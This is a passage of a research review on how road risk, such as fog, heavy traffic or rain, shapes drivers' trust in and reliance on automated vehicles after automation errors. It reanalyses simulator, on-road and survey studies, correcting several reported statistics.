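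The experiment measures how much leaving out a warning lowers trust. Every drive contained a failure, so the result doesn't show that a failure itself lowers trust less in heavy traffic. Measuring the effect of the failure would also have required a drive without one. Suppose drivers would have rated such a drive 5.5 in either kind of traffic. A failure with a warning would then have lowered trust by 0.54 points in light traffic and 1.15 in heavy traffic, so risk would have amplified its effect. A silent failure would have lowered trust by 1.61 points in both. If drivers would instead have rated a faultless drive 4.9 in heavy traffic and still 5.5 in light traffic, the failure with a warning would have lowered trust by about the same amount in both, and the silent failure would have lowered it less in heavy traffic.

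So the UCLA result can be consistent with the amplification that Rovira and colleagues found. The two interactions appear to point in opposite directions because one compares a failure with a success, while the other compares a silent failure with an announced one.

The UCLA paper also contains no ratings of perceived risk, so the heavier traffic may not have felt more dangerous. Before the experiment, 74 per cent of participants agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, but after four failures in one session only 28 per cent did. The researchers varied the order of the drives so that this decline wouldn't favour any one condition, but many of the ratings still came from people who had already learned to expect a failure.

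Of the five experiments that combined errors with some form of risk, only the Michigan one lacks a reported test of the interaction:

| Study | What changed the risk | Was the interaction tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | Straight or curvy road | No test reported | Misses cost more trust than false alarms; curves raised perceived risk |
| Rovira and colleagues | Speed and traffic in written stories | Yes, significant | A failure cost about 0.8 points at low risk and 1.6 at high risk |
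| *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* | Messages about the safety of self-driving cars | Yes, not significant | Errors cost 1.8 to 1.9 points whatever people had heard |
| Mishler | Day or night | Yes, not significant | Drivers didn't find the night harder, so the comparison failed |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Light or heavy traffic | Yes, but for silent against announced failures | Silence cost 1.07 points in light traffic and 0.46 in heavy traffic |

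## Does risk change how strongly trust shapes what drivers do?

Even if an error reduces drivers' trust by the same amount on every road, risk could change how strongly their remaining trust affects what they do. The Michigan fog experiment tested this by combining clear air or fog with reliable or unreliable warnings. Petersen and colleagues published preliminary results in 2018, and Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published the completed analysis of 37 drivers in 2021.

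The preliminary results were trust ratings from the 27 drivers who had filled in their questionnaires online. False alarms lowered trust, while fog made little difference. The 2021 analysis found the same, and also that trust grew over time when the warnings were reliable. The false alarms seem to have had a lasting effect, because all three came in the first half of a drive and drivers still reported lower trust after five encounters in a row with correct warnings.

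### Two links out of four changed

To find out whether fog changes the *effect* of trust, researchers need an equation for behaviour:

watching = c₀ + c₁·trust + c₂·fog + c₃·(trust × fog)

Drivers who trust the car more usually watch the road less, so c₁ is negative. If c₃ is positive, it cancels part of c₁, and trust has less influence on watching in fog than in clear air. Researchers can fit the same kind of equation with unreliable warnings in place of fog, or with the letter-search score in place of watching. That makes four tests, and Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found a change in two of them:

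| | Link from trust to the letter-search score | Link from trust to watching the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable rather than unreliable warnings** | Stronger | No significant change |
| **Fog rather than clear air** | No significant change | Weaker |

(One of the paper's highlights has reliability *reducing* the effect of trust on the score. This presumably refers to low reliability, since the abstract clearly describes high reliability as strengthening it.)

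The two significant results out of four are probably not both flukes. If risk made no difference, four independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result 19 per cent of the time, but two or more only 1.4 per cent. The empty cells are weaker evidence, because a test with 37 drivers can easily miss an interaction. The table therefore doesn't show that fog affects only watching or that false alarms affect only the score.

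In both cases, trust influenced behaviour less when risk was higher. Petersen and colleagues had written in 2018 that internal risk makes trust more important, but the finished experiment showed the opposite.

### Why trust pays off when warnings are good

The letter-search result may have little to do with feeling at risk. A driver who trusts a warning system that is always right can keep searching until it gives a warning. A driver who trusts a system with 30 per cent false alarms does the same, but also stops searching to respond to hazards that aren't there, so trusting that system earns fewer points.

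The experimenters assigned the weather and the warnings but could not assign trust, which drivers rated after they had finished searching for letters. Two of the five trust questions were about whether the automation enables "safe multi-tasking". Drivers who had just found a lot of letters had good reason to answer yes, so their scores may have influenced their trust ratings, as well as the other way around.

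An experiment from the same laboratory shows that the quality of the warnings can change the effect of trust even when the road stays the same. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people drove on a clear highway with four stopped vehicles per drive. The car gave no messages on one drive, announced each stopped vehicle on another, and on a third also told the driver whether to take control.

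Either kind of message raised trust and cut the share of time spent watching the road from 18 per cent to about 12. But trust had a strong positive effect on the letter-search score only when the car also told drivers what to do. The interaction coefficient was 3.83 letters (standard error 1.27), in drives where people found about 143 letters. (The researchers report a *p*-value below 0.001, but their t of 3.02 corresponds to about 0.005.) A driver who hears only that a vehicle is ahead must look up to see which lane it is in, however much they trust the car.

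### Was it the fog or the timing of the warning?

Trust may have been less closely linked to watching in fog because fog feels dangerous, so even drivers who trust the car look up. But fog also made looking up less useful. In clear air, a driver who glanced up every six seconds would see a stopped vehicle before the warning, while in fog even a driver who watched constantly would not.

Drivers with little trust would then have had less reason to watch in fog than in clear air. This would weaken the link just as well as fear would, but by changing the behaviour of different people. Here are some invented shares of time spent watching the road:

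| | Low-trust driver | High-trust driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear air** | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| **Fog, if danger makes trusting drivers look up** | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| **Fog, if looking up gives no earlier notice** | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

The interaction is identical in the two foggy rows, so we can't use c₃ to tell whether danger or timing is the cause. The difference shows in average watching, which rises from 15 to 18 per cent if danger is the cause and falls to 12 per cent if timing is.

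One weakness of the timing explanation is that it assumes drivers with little trust still counted on the car to warn them. A driver who feared that a warning might never come would have to look up more often in fog. To have four seconds to steer or brake, that driver must look up at least every ten seconds in clear air, where a vehicle is visible for 14 seconds, and every three seconds in fog, where it is visible for seven. By that reasoning, fog should have made distrustful drivers watch more and strengthened the link. But the system never missed a vehicle, although it gave false alarms, so after a few encounters these drivers may have learned that no warning meant no vehicle ahead and stopped worrying.

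This evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. An experimenter could test them by sounding the warning in clear air as soon as the vehicle comes into view, 14 seconds ahead. If trust then had less influence on watching, fog wouldn't be needed to explain the result. The drivers in the fog experiment also rated perceived risk after every drive. If danger was the cause, trust's influence on watching should have weakened most among those who rated the risk in fog highest.

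### Does trust matter only when there is risk?

A flight-simulator study suggests the opposite of the fog experiment. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that an alarm system's errors affect behaviour through trust only when something is at risk and the operator faces an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system.

To test this, researchers had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while also dealing with a signalling system. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk one. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. Everyone used two versions of the system, one 90 per cent reliable and the other 60 per cent reliable.

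False alarms reduced compliance but not reliance (in the narrow sense used in alarm research), while misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Earlier researchers had attributed this difference to two kinds of trust, one in alarms and one in silence. Chancey and colleagues found that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayesian analysis can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

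An alarm forces operators to decide whether to act, which may explain the difference. When the system is silent, they have no such decision to make, so after it misses a few events they may start checking more often without considering how much they trust it. This matters for driving experiments that measure monitoring, because drivers do most of their monitoring while the car is silent.

In moderated mediation, a third variable (here, risk) changes how much of an effect passes through the mediator (here, trust). Suppose a higher rate of false alarms lowers trust by one point in both a high-risk and a low-risk group. Each lost point of trust reduces compliance by eight percentage points in the high-risk group, but by only one in the low-risk group. The false alarms then reduce compliance through trust by 1 × 8 = 8 percentage points in the high-risk group and 1 × 1 = 1 in the low-risk group.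 Statisticians call these products conditional indirect effects because each applies under one risk condition.

The study found such effects only in the high-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), the dissertation behind the article, describes the three components of trust that participants rated, which come from Lee and See: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). False alarms affected compliance through purpose and reliance through process, even though they had no overall effect on reliance. This can happen when an effect through trust and an opposing effect by some other route roughly cancel out.

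An indirect effect that appears only under high risk doesn't show that risk changes how strongly trust influences behaviour. The indirect effect is the effect of errors on trust multiplied by the effect of trust on behaviour, and risk could have changed either. Suppose false alarms lowered trust by two points in the high-risk group and a quarter of a point in the low-risk group, and each lost point lowered compliance by four percentage points in both. The indirect effects would be reductions of 8 and 1 percentage points, but only because risk changed how much false alarms damaged trust. Trust would have influenced compliance equally in both groups.

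The groups were also small. If the researchers divided people evenly, only about 22 faced high risk with a system prone to false alarms. With so few people, an indirect effect could be significant in one group and not in the other even if the two effects don't reliably differ. Separate tests on straight and curvy roads can mislead for the same reason.

The dissertation and the article also differ on which risk is necessary, since in the dissertation the operator must recognise a risk in *not* depending on the system, while in the article there must be a risk in depending on it. A driver in fog faces both risks, because it is dangerous to ignore a warning and also dangerous to look away from the road just because no warning has come. The first risk might make trust matter more to whether drivers obey an alarm, and the second might make them watch the road however much they trust the system.

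The results of the two experiments could therefore both be right. The experiments measured different behaviour and may also have covered different ranges of risk. Drivers in the Michigan simulator lost 25 points for a collision in any weather, so they had something to lose even on the clear drives. If trust matters most at moderate risk, as the threshold rule implies, the flight simulator experiment may have covered the range in which trust's influence grows with risk, while the fog experiment covered the range in which it shrinks.

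### When hands and ratings disagree

Risk can change the link between trust and behaviour only if the behaviour reflects trust. *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) compared trust ratings with how high drivers held their hands on the steering wheel. In earlier research, drivers who trusted the automation less held their hands higher.

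The 25 drivers went through eight near-collisions at junctions and motorway merges. An experimenter in a second, linked simulator drove the other vehicle and timed its approach to each participant. The automation behaved the same way for everyone, but some participants received instructions for a Level 2 car and others for a Level 3 car. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top) at five moments around each collision alert.

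| | Level 2 group | Level 3 group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand position (1 to 5)** | 3.60 | 2.45 | Significant (*p* = 0.007) |
| **First trust questionnaire** | 3.56 | 3.70 | Not significant |
| **Second trust questionnaire** | 6.88 | 8.53 | Not significant (*p* = 0.19) |

Petkac and colleagues conclude that hand position shows a loss of trust that questionnaires do not detect, perhaps because people's memory of the drive had faded by the time they answered. A simpler explanation is that the experimenters told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, but told the Level 3 group only to be ready to take over. Most of the difference in hand position could come from people following these instructions, regardless of how much they trusted the car. The researchers warn that instructions may have affected behaviour, but they discuss this for the Level 3 group, not for the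 Level 2 group, whose instruction was more directly about hand position.

Within the groups, hand position was mostly unrelated to trust ratings. The one significant correlation, −0.65 in the Level 3 group, was the opposite of what was expected, since drivers who reported *less* distrust held their hands higher. Drivers also raised their hands slightly as a collision approached, which the researchers interpret as declining trust. They report *p* = 0.03 for this rise, but an F of 2.86 with their corrected degrees of freedom (1.69 and 39.01) gives a *p* of about 0.08. Even if the rise is real, drivers might only have been getting ready to steer.

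All eight scenarios were dangerous, so the experiment can't show whether risk was the reason trust didn't predict behaviour. It does show how a rule can stop trust from affecting what drivers do. If the law or an experimenter requires everyone to hold the wheel, trusting and distrustful drivers will behave in much the same way. Fog could have a similar effect if drivers habitually watch the road in bad weather.

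### A model with thresholds for trust and risk

Questionnaires after a drive can't show which feeling came first when a driver switched the automation off. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, tried to follow this sequence second by second. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with Level 3 automation that they could turn on or off at will. Construction zones along the route forced the car into the opposite lane, past animated workers. When the car stopped at certain junctions, drivers rated their trust, mental workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to a range of 0 to 1.

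The model has three continuous variables (trust, perceived risk and workload) and one that is either on or off (whether the driver is using the automation). "Hybrid" refers to this mixture. Each continuous variable follows the same rule. For trust it is:

trust in the next second = *a* × trust now + *b* × construction + *c*

Here *construction* is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* measures how much of the present feeling carries over, *b* is the effect of a construction zone, and *c* is a steady drift. Construction zones typically lowered trust and raised perceived risk and workload. In the model, perceived risk and trust do not directly affect each other.

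A second rule uses these feelings to determine whether the automation is on. It is on if at least one of three conditions is met: trust is above the driver's personal threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

In an invented example, a driver has *a* = 0.98, *b* = −0.004 and *c* = 0.014. On ordinary roads, this driver's trust settles at 0.7. In a construction zone it falls towards 0.5, dropping below 0.65 after 15 seconds. If the driver's trust threshold is 0.65, the zone feels risky and the workload is bearable, the model predicts that the driver will take over then.

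The "or" in the second rule makes perceived risk a moderator. The driver uses the automation however little they trust it until perceived risk passes its threshold, after which trust determines whether they use it. This resembles Chancey's proposal, but Jeevanandam and Jain assumed the rule before fitting the model, so a good fit wouldn't by itself show that the rule is correct.

The fitted thresholds give little support to the idea that risk switches the influence of trust on and off during the drive. For that to happen, a driver would have to cross the thresholds for both trust and perceived risk, and only two of the 16 drivers did. Six crossed only the trust threshold, three crossed only the perceived risk threshold, one crossed the thresholds for trust and workload, and four crossed none. The model reproduced the ratings of the two drivers who crossed both thresholds poorly, missing the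 researchers' own standard for a good fit on all three feelings.

### How well does the model predict?

The model correctly reproduced whether the automation was on or off more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many drivers rarely switched the automation on or off. For one driver, the model never predicted a switch and still scored 89.8 per cent. Two others scored 100 per cent without crossing a threshold.

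A harder test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven drivers whom the model had fitted best. Accuracy averaged about 71 per cent. It was above 80 per cent for four drivers, 67 for one, and only 41 and 36 for the other two. In the most impressive case, the model learned from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of driving, then predicted all three of the driver's later takeovers. In one of the failures, the driver's workload hadn't changed at all in the first half, so the model couldn't learn what would change it.

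In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), the same researchers replaced the fixed "or" with a decision tree that finds the rule for each driver. The tree uses the cut-off values that best separate the moments when the automation was on from those when it was off. With the two cuts they allowed, the tree could produce either an "or" rule or an "and" rule. The driver whose tree they describe in detail tended to use the automation when perceived risk was below 0.3 *and* trust was above 0.65.

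The two rules imply opposite kinds of moderation. Leaving workload aside:

| | The 2025 rule ("or") | This driver's rule ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk is low** | Automation on, whatever the trust | On only if trust is high |
| **Perceived risk is high** | On only if trust is high | Automation off, whatever the trust |

Trust matters only on a risky road under the first rule, and only on a safe road under the second. The second rule fits the fog experiment better, because trust had less influence in that experiment when visibility was poor. But this rule describes one person, and the tree learned it from about four minutes of driving.

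Predictions for the 15 drivers in this analysis were moderately good. Each score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of reliance to a random moment with the automation on than to one with it off, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The new method averaged 0.74 for predictions 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 for predictions a minute ahead, compared with 0.67 and 0.68 for a version that received no new information after the first part of the drive. Scores varied widely between drivers, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

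The automation never made a mistake in either study, though drivers didn't know it wouldn't. The models can describe how construction zones change trust, perceived risk and use of the automation, but they haven't been tested on what drivers do after a false alarm or a miss.

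## Do drivers rely less on automation when the drive is riskier?

The most direct evidence on whether risk reduces reliance comes from Ebinger and colleagues. They had 40 people aged 19 to 52, none with much experience of automated driving, travel the same 33 kilometres of simulated motorway three times in a Level 3 car. The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants faced the threat of losing half their payment, although everyone received the full amount.

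All three measures changed as one would expect of cautious drivers:

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| **Average trust (1 to 7)** | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| **Manual takeovers per drive** | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| **Share of gaze on the video** | 42% | 27% |

Drivers switched the automation off more often in the high-risk drive. They also watched the driving more, with the share of their gaze on it rising from about 58 to 73 per cent. Each difference was highly significant (*p* < 0.001), although the takeover counts came from only 34 drivers and the gaze figures from 33. The results therefore support the prediction of vigilance in danger and count against the rival prediction of need.

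### Was it the rain or the swerving?

Trust fell by almost two points in this experiment, while fog alone had little effect on trust in the Michigan simulator. The swerves probably explain much of this difference. Ebinger and colleagues asked for trust ratings 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so participants gave half their ratings in the high-risk drive just after watching the car drift towards the next lane.

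The swerves could also explain the takeovers. Drivers took over two more times in the high-risk drive, but that drive also had four more swerves. A driver who grabs the wheel when the car swerves is reacting to the automation, and might do the same in good weather. The change in gaze is harder to attribute to any one cause. Rain makes the road more worrying, a car that has swerved once may swerve again, and a driver with money at stake has a reason to watch for both.

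Everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their predictions, because trust usually grows as people use automation. That argument addresses familiarity, but they had also told participants that each drive used a different version of the system. People who had just had a smooth ride could reasonably conclude that the next version was worse. If half the participants had driven the swerving version first, the researchers could have checked whether this comparison exaggerated the loss of trust.

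The road itself may still matter. In *Assessing Drivers’ Trust in Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tested 26 people in another Level 3 simulator and found that trust was lower on more complex roads. They don't report whether participants also relied on the automation less.

### What happened after a failure?

In the third drive, the car failed outright twice, each time swerving into the middle lane for about 20 seconds. The failures happened 4 and 9 kilometres into the drive for half the drivers, and at about 22 and 27 kilometres for the other half.

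Among drivers who met the failures early, trust fell significantly after the first failure. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully over the next two ratings. Ebinger and colleagues attribute this pattern to drivers' mental models, their understanding of what the system does and why. A failure contradicts that understanding at once, but drivers need time to revise it. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure drivers' mental models.

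Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then returned to about their earlier level. The researchers found no sign of a slower recovery in gaze. However, they averaged gaze over one-minute periods, while the trust ratings referred to single moments, so they couldn't tell whether gaze recovers faster than trust.

Two earlier experiments outside driving gave conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more. In one, people rated their trust at the end of the session, and late failures reduced it more, perhaps because people remembered them best. In the other, the researchers added up changes in trust during the session, and early failures reduced it more. Ebinger and colleagues point out that adding up changes makes early failures look worse, because after a late failure the session ends before people can give many low ratings.

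They compared the ratings just before and just after the failure instead. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.629). With 20 drivers in each group, this is only weak evidence that timing doesn't matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop 19 percentage points larger after late failures to a drop 12 points larger after early ones.

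The researchers didn't vary risk in the third drive, so they could not test whether a failure costs more trust when the drive is risky. Comparing the second and third drives doesn't help, because the swerves in the rain were slight and those in the third drive were strong. A proper test would put the same strong swerve into a sunny drive and a rainy one, and compare each with a drive in the same weather without a swerve.

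Drivers also had to pause the YouTube video by hand, either before or after dealing with the swerve, and the researchers noticed that this complicated the drivers' reactions. Some may have taken over late because they were busy with the tablet, not because they trusted the car.

### Supervising a Toyota on public roads

Drivers on real roads changed their behaviour much less. Stapel and colleagues had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla for about an hour around Delft and Rotterdam. The route included a quiet highway and a busy one with three to five lanes in each direction. It also included what the researchers call a curvy motorway, which had one narrow lane in each direction, roundabouts and a limit of 80 km/h.

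The researchers told drivers when to use the driving support and when to drive by hand, so the experiment can't show whether people would choose to switch it off on a harder road. While using it, drivers steered against the lane-centring system 3.1 times a minute, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the roads. They cancelled the cruise control more often on the curvy road, but mostly because they had to slow down for roundabouts. Afterwards, they said they felt less comfortable using the support on roundabouts and in unstable traffic than on quiet, congested or curvy roads.

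Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked drivers how much they trusted the situation and, separately, how much they trusted the automation. Trust in the situation was 2.8 percentage points lower on the busy highway than on the quiet one. Trust in the automation didn't differ significantly between the roads (*p* = 0.408). Drivers seem to have noticed the heavier traffic without losing trust in the automation because of it.

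There are several possible reasons why trust in the automation stayed the same:

- The roads may not have felt different enough. Drivers signalled danger by pressing a sensor on the thumb, and what they signalled did not depend on the type of road (*p* = 0.682). Many forgot to press, though, so a real difference could have gone unrecorded.
- The Toyota's steering support can't keep the car in its lane without the driver's help. A bend is therefore mostly the driver's problem, and says little about whether the support is working.
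- Drivers were already correcting the steering every 20 seconds or so. Stapel and colleagues suggest that these conflicts may have taught them the system's limits so thoroughly that more conflict had no further effect.

The difference between the two trust questions may also help explain the simulator results. Ebinger and colleagues asked only how much drivers trusted "the system at the moment", so some of the drop in those ratings in heavy rain could have been distrust of the situation rather than the system.

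Drivers kept their feet nearer the pedals on the quiet highway than on the busy one, the opposite of what we would expect if they were more vigilant in busy traffic. But the quiet highway always came first, and the researchers think people wanted a more comfortable position as the drive went on. Changes in a driver's trust from one part of the drive to another were unrelated to how long their feet were away from the pedals (*r* = −0.02).

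### Motorways and rural roads

When drivers are free to choose, they do seem to use automation somewhat less on rural roads. Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg (2023), in *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers’ Automation*, let 38 people drive a Tesla Model S around a 24-kilometre course near Berlin. On three stretches of motorway and three of rural road, the experimenters noted whether the driver handed control to the car at least once. That gave 114 observations for each kind of road:

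| | Motorway | Rural road |
|---|---|---|
| **No automation** | 6 | 15 |
| **Speed control only** | 21 | 27 |
| **Speed and steering** | 87 | 72 |

The difference is less certain than the published tests imply. For the rise in drives without automation, Halama and colleagues report an impossible χ² of 86.81 from McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no observations. The test uses only the pairs in which the driver used automation on one road but not the other. It squares the difference between the number of pairs in each direction, then divides by the total number of these pairs. The difference is 15 − 6 = 9, so there must be at least 9 such pairs, and the table allows at most 21. χ² is therefore between 81/21 ≈ 3.9 and 81/9 = 9, which gives a *p*-value between 0.003 and 0.05. Even this range treats three observations of the same driver as if they came from three people.

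It is also unclear whether risk was the reason. After each stretch, drivers rated how critical it had seemed to use the automation when the car offered it. These ratings did not differ significantly between the roads (*p* = 0.20), but ratings of trust, usefulness and appropriateness did. Drivers may have thought that the Tesla would cope badly with poor lane markings, or the car may have offered to take over less often on rural roads.

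The ratings allow a rough test of whether the type of road changes the link between trust and use. Trust correlated with use about equally on motorways (0.29) and rural roads (0.21). Criticality correlated with use at −0.32 on motorways and −0.14 on rural roads, and only the motorway correlation was significant. Halama and colleagues conclude that criticality was related to use only on motorways, but the two correlations did not differ significantly when compared directly (*p* of about 0.16).

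### An "interaction" that is really mediation

A survey of Level 2 drivers by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, does not supply the missing evidence about moderation. They analysed answers from 1,137 people, about a third of whom drove Teslas, and write that perceived safety "interacted with automation use through trust". Although "interacted" suggests moderation, an effect that passes through trust is mediation.

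In their model, people who felt safer in the car trusted it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.69), and people who trusted it more used the automation more often (0.21). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.14, so a driver one standard deviation above average in perceived safety should, through greater trust, be about 0.14 standard deviations above average in use. Once the researchers accounted for trust, perceived safety had no significant relationship with use (−0.07). The model has no interaction term for perceived safety and trust, so it doesn't test whether either one changes the other's effect on use.

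Causation may also run in the other direction, since people who use the automation every day have more chances to learn that it works. And the survey measured whether drivers felt safe, relaxed or anxious "most of the time", which reveals little about what they would do in fog.

### Would you send the machine if someone could get hurt?

An experiment on delegation did test moderation, with reliance as the outcome. In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 people each make 108 quick decisions about how to transport a package through a city, a warehouse or a hospital. They could send an automated vehicle or choose manual delivery, which always succeeded but involved labour costs. The screen showed how reliable the vehicle had been in the past (60, 80 or 100 per cent) and what it might hit.

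The researchers alternately set the manual profit 10 per cent above and 10 per cent below the automated vehicle's average earnings, so a person who cared only about money should have chosen automation about half the time. Participants chose automation 64 per cent of the time when only the vehicle could be damaged, and 73 per cent when other people's property was also at risk. When the vehicle could injure people, they chose automation only 36 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent when property was also at risk. The kind of harm therefore mattered more than the number of things at risk. In interviews, participants said that no amount of money could justify an injury.

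Risk and reliability had a significant interaction (F(6, 252) = 13.46, *p* < 0.001). The published averages show roughly how it worked. For example, reliance averaged 36.4 per cent over the three levels of reliability when people alone were at risk, and 83.5 per cent with the perfect vehicle, so it must have averaged about 13 per cent with the two imperfect ones. Similar arithmetic for the other conditions gives:

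| | Perfect vehicle | Imperfect vehicle (60 or 80%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody could get hurt** | 97% | 54% | 43 points |
| **Somebody could get hurt** | 82% | 18% | 64 points |

Unreliability reduced drivers' reliance about 1.5 times as much when someone could get hurt as when no one could. The possibility of injury seems to amplify the effect of unreliability, which makes sense because a vehicle that never fails wouldn't injure anyone.

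However, this result depends on the scale. The odds of relying on the imperfect vehicle were about 29 times lower than for the perfect one when nobody could get hurt, and about 20 times lower when somebody could. By that measure, unreliability reduced reliance slightly less when people were at risk. After each decision, participants saw how much they had earned and whether anyone had been hurt, but the researchers don't report how a failure affected the next decision.

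### A test with false alarms, a miss and fog

In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) varied both risk and automation errors in a driving simulator. Participants played Tetris in a Level 3 car that sometimes asked them to take over. Each completed one drive with four correct requests and another in which one request was a false alarm and one necessary request never came. The high-risk group drove in fog after watching videos of automated cars malfunctioning, while the low-risk group drove in sunshine after watching videos of such cars spotting hazards.

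Each time drivers' eyes paused on the centre of the road, they stayed there longer in the high-risk group and in drives with errors. The interaction between risk and errors was also significant (*p* = 0.034). Researchers would expect this pattern if risk changed how much an error makes drivers watch the road, but there are several reasons for caution.

The published effect sizes imply that only about 25 of the 67 drivers contributed to this analysis. If Avetisyan and colleagues tested the interaction on all 18 gaze and body measures they list, about one should have been significant by chance, and two were (the other was heart rate). A longer pause also doesn't necessarily mean more time watching. Errors changed how *often* drivers looked at the road and at the game, but the researchers report no such effect of risk. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the risk they said they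 perceived, so the videos or the poor visibility could have affected gaze without making the drive feel more dangerous.

### Experiments in which risk didn't reduce trust or reliance

People can even trust automation more when the stakes are higher. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019), 40 people used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching four engine gauges. An alarm helped with the gauges, but 30 per cent of its warnings were false. The researchers told half the participants that they would have to stay longer if they performed badly. They never carried out the threat, but it raised perceived risk from 30 to 44 on a scale from 5 to 60.

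Risk made little difference to trust in the alarm's performance when the joystick task was easy (45.2 with the threat and 46.3 without). When the task was hard, people under threat trusted the alarm more (48.5 against 42.8). In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were 4.6 times as likely if risk and workload interacted as if they did not, which is moderate evidence. Oddly, participants rated the easy and hard versions as almost equally demanding, so if workload was the reason, they didn't notice the difference in workload.

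Pearson (2016) describes an experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which people planning a military route could follow an automated tool or a human adviser. They relied on the tool more when the risk of attack was higher. Lyons and Stokes didn't measure trust in either source. In the high-risk condition, the human adviser gave no reasons and always recommended a route that contradicted the record of past attacks. People may have turned to the tool because the human's advice looked bad.

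Evidence is mixed on whether drivers rely less on navigation advice when the drive is riskier. In a route-planning experiment by Perkins and colleagues, people relied less on automated advice when a cover story described greater hazards along the road. But Ebinger and colleagues cite a finding that reliance on navigation suggestions did not fall in riskier situations.

They also cite an experiment by Hoesterey and Onnasch in which people's trust in a decision aid did not match how much they checked its advice. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and had to cross a ramp, sometimes just above the ground and sometimes at a great height, where a wrong decision could end in a simulated fall. They may have trusted the aid and still checked the readings, because checking takes only a few seconds and even a simulated fall is unpleasant.

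### What would the driver do instead?

Much of the disagreement makes sense if we ask what people could do instead of relying on the machine. Let *p*ₐ be the chance of an accident with the automation and *p*ₘ the chance without it. Relying on the automation is worthwhile when

(*p*ₐ − *p*ₘ) × harm < benefit of relying

Suppose the benefit of relying on the car, such as watching a video or saving effort, is worth $2. Suppose also that the car would crash 3 times in 100,000 drives and the driver once. If a crash costs $50,000, relying on the car adds $1 to the expected cost of crashes, so the driver should rely on it. If a crash costs $200,000, relying on the car adds $4, so the driver should drive manually. But if the driver is the one who crashes three times as often, relying on the car saves $1 in the first case and $4 in the second, so higher stakes are a reason to rely on it more.

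In the delegation experiment, manual delivery never failed, so *p*ₘ was zero and a threat to people could only be a reason not to use the automation. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, the alternative to the automation was poor, and reliance rose. In Ebinger and colleagues' high-risk drive, rain made manual driving harder, but the car also swerved, and the drivers were used to driving manually and new to automation. Many would have thought it safer to drive themselves. The Toyota drivers were steering throughout, so relying on the car was hardly different from driving it.

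The same drivers gave some indication of how people might use automation when they are less fit to drive than it is. Their average agreement with using the automation when tired was 71 per cent. Eight said they would always use it while intoxicated and nine said they never would, but all 17 said they would never drive themselves in that state.

Workload could have a similar effect. A person struggling with the joystick in Sato and colleagues' experiment had little attention left for the gauges, so the alarm was more useful to them, especially when performing badly had consequences. That would explain a greater willingness to use the alarm, but it would explain higher *trust* only if people came to think better of the alarm because they needed it.

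Drivers can watch the road while keeping the automation on, so danger can make them watch more even if the automation is safer than they are. This may be why Ebinger and colleagues found that drivers watched the road more under risk, while experiments in which people had to choose between the machine and an alternative sometimes found more reliance on the machine under risk and sometimes less.

An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the car and the weather the same and varying only the manual steering, so that it feels normal to some drivers and sluggish to others. If the explanation is right, raising the penalty for a crash should lead drivers with normal steering to switch the automation off more often, and drivers with sluggish steering to leave it on.

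## When does perceived risk fail to warn drivers, and what can the car do about it?

Drivers who sense danger tend to watch the road more. This protects them if the scenes that feel dangerous are also the ones where the automation is likely to fail, and often they are. Thick fog, for example, is unpleasant for a driver and hard on a camera. But people judge a scene mostly by the traffic around them, while the automation depends on what its sensors can pick out, so the two don't always agree:

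| | Feels calm | Feels risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation copes** | An empty motorway in clear weather | Another vehicle merges a few metres ahead, and the car brakes in time |
| **Automation is likely to fail** | Low sun dazzles the cameras, while the driver lowers the visor and sees well enough | Thick fog hides the vehicle ahead from the driver and the cameras |

Taking over during the merge wastes a little effort, but the low sun is much more dangerous because nothing prompts the driver to look up.

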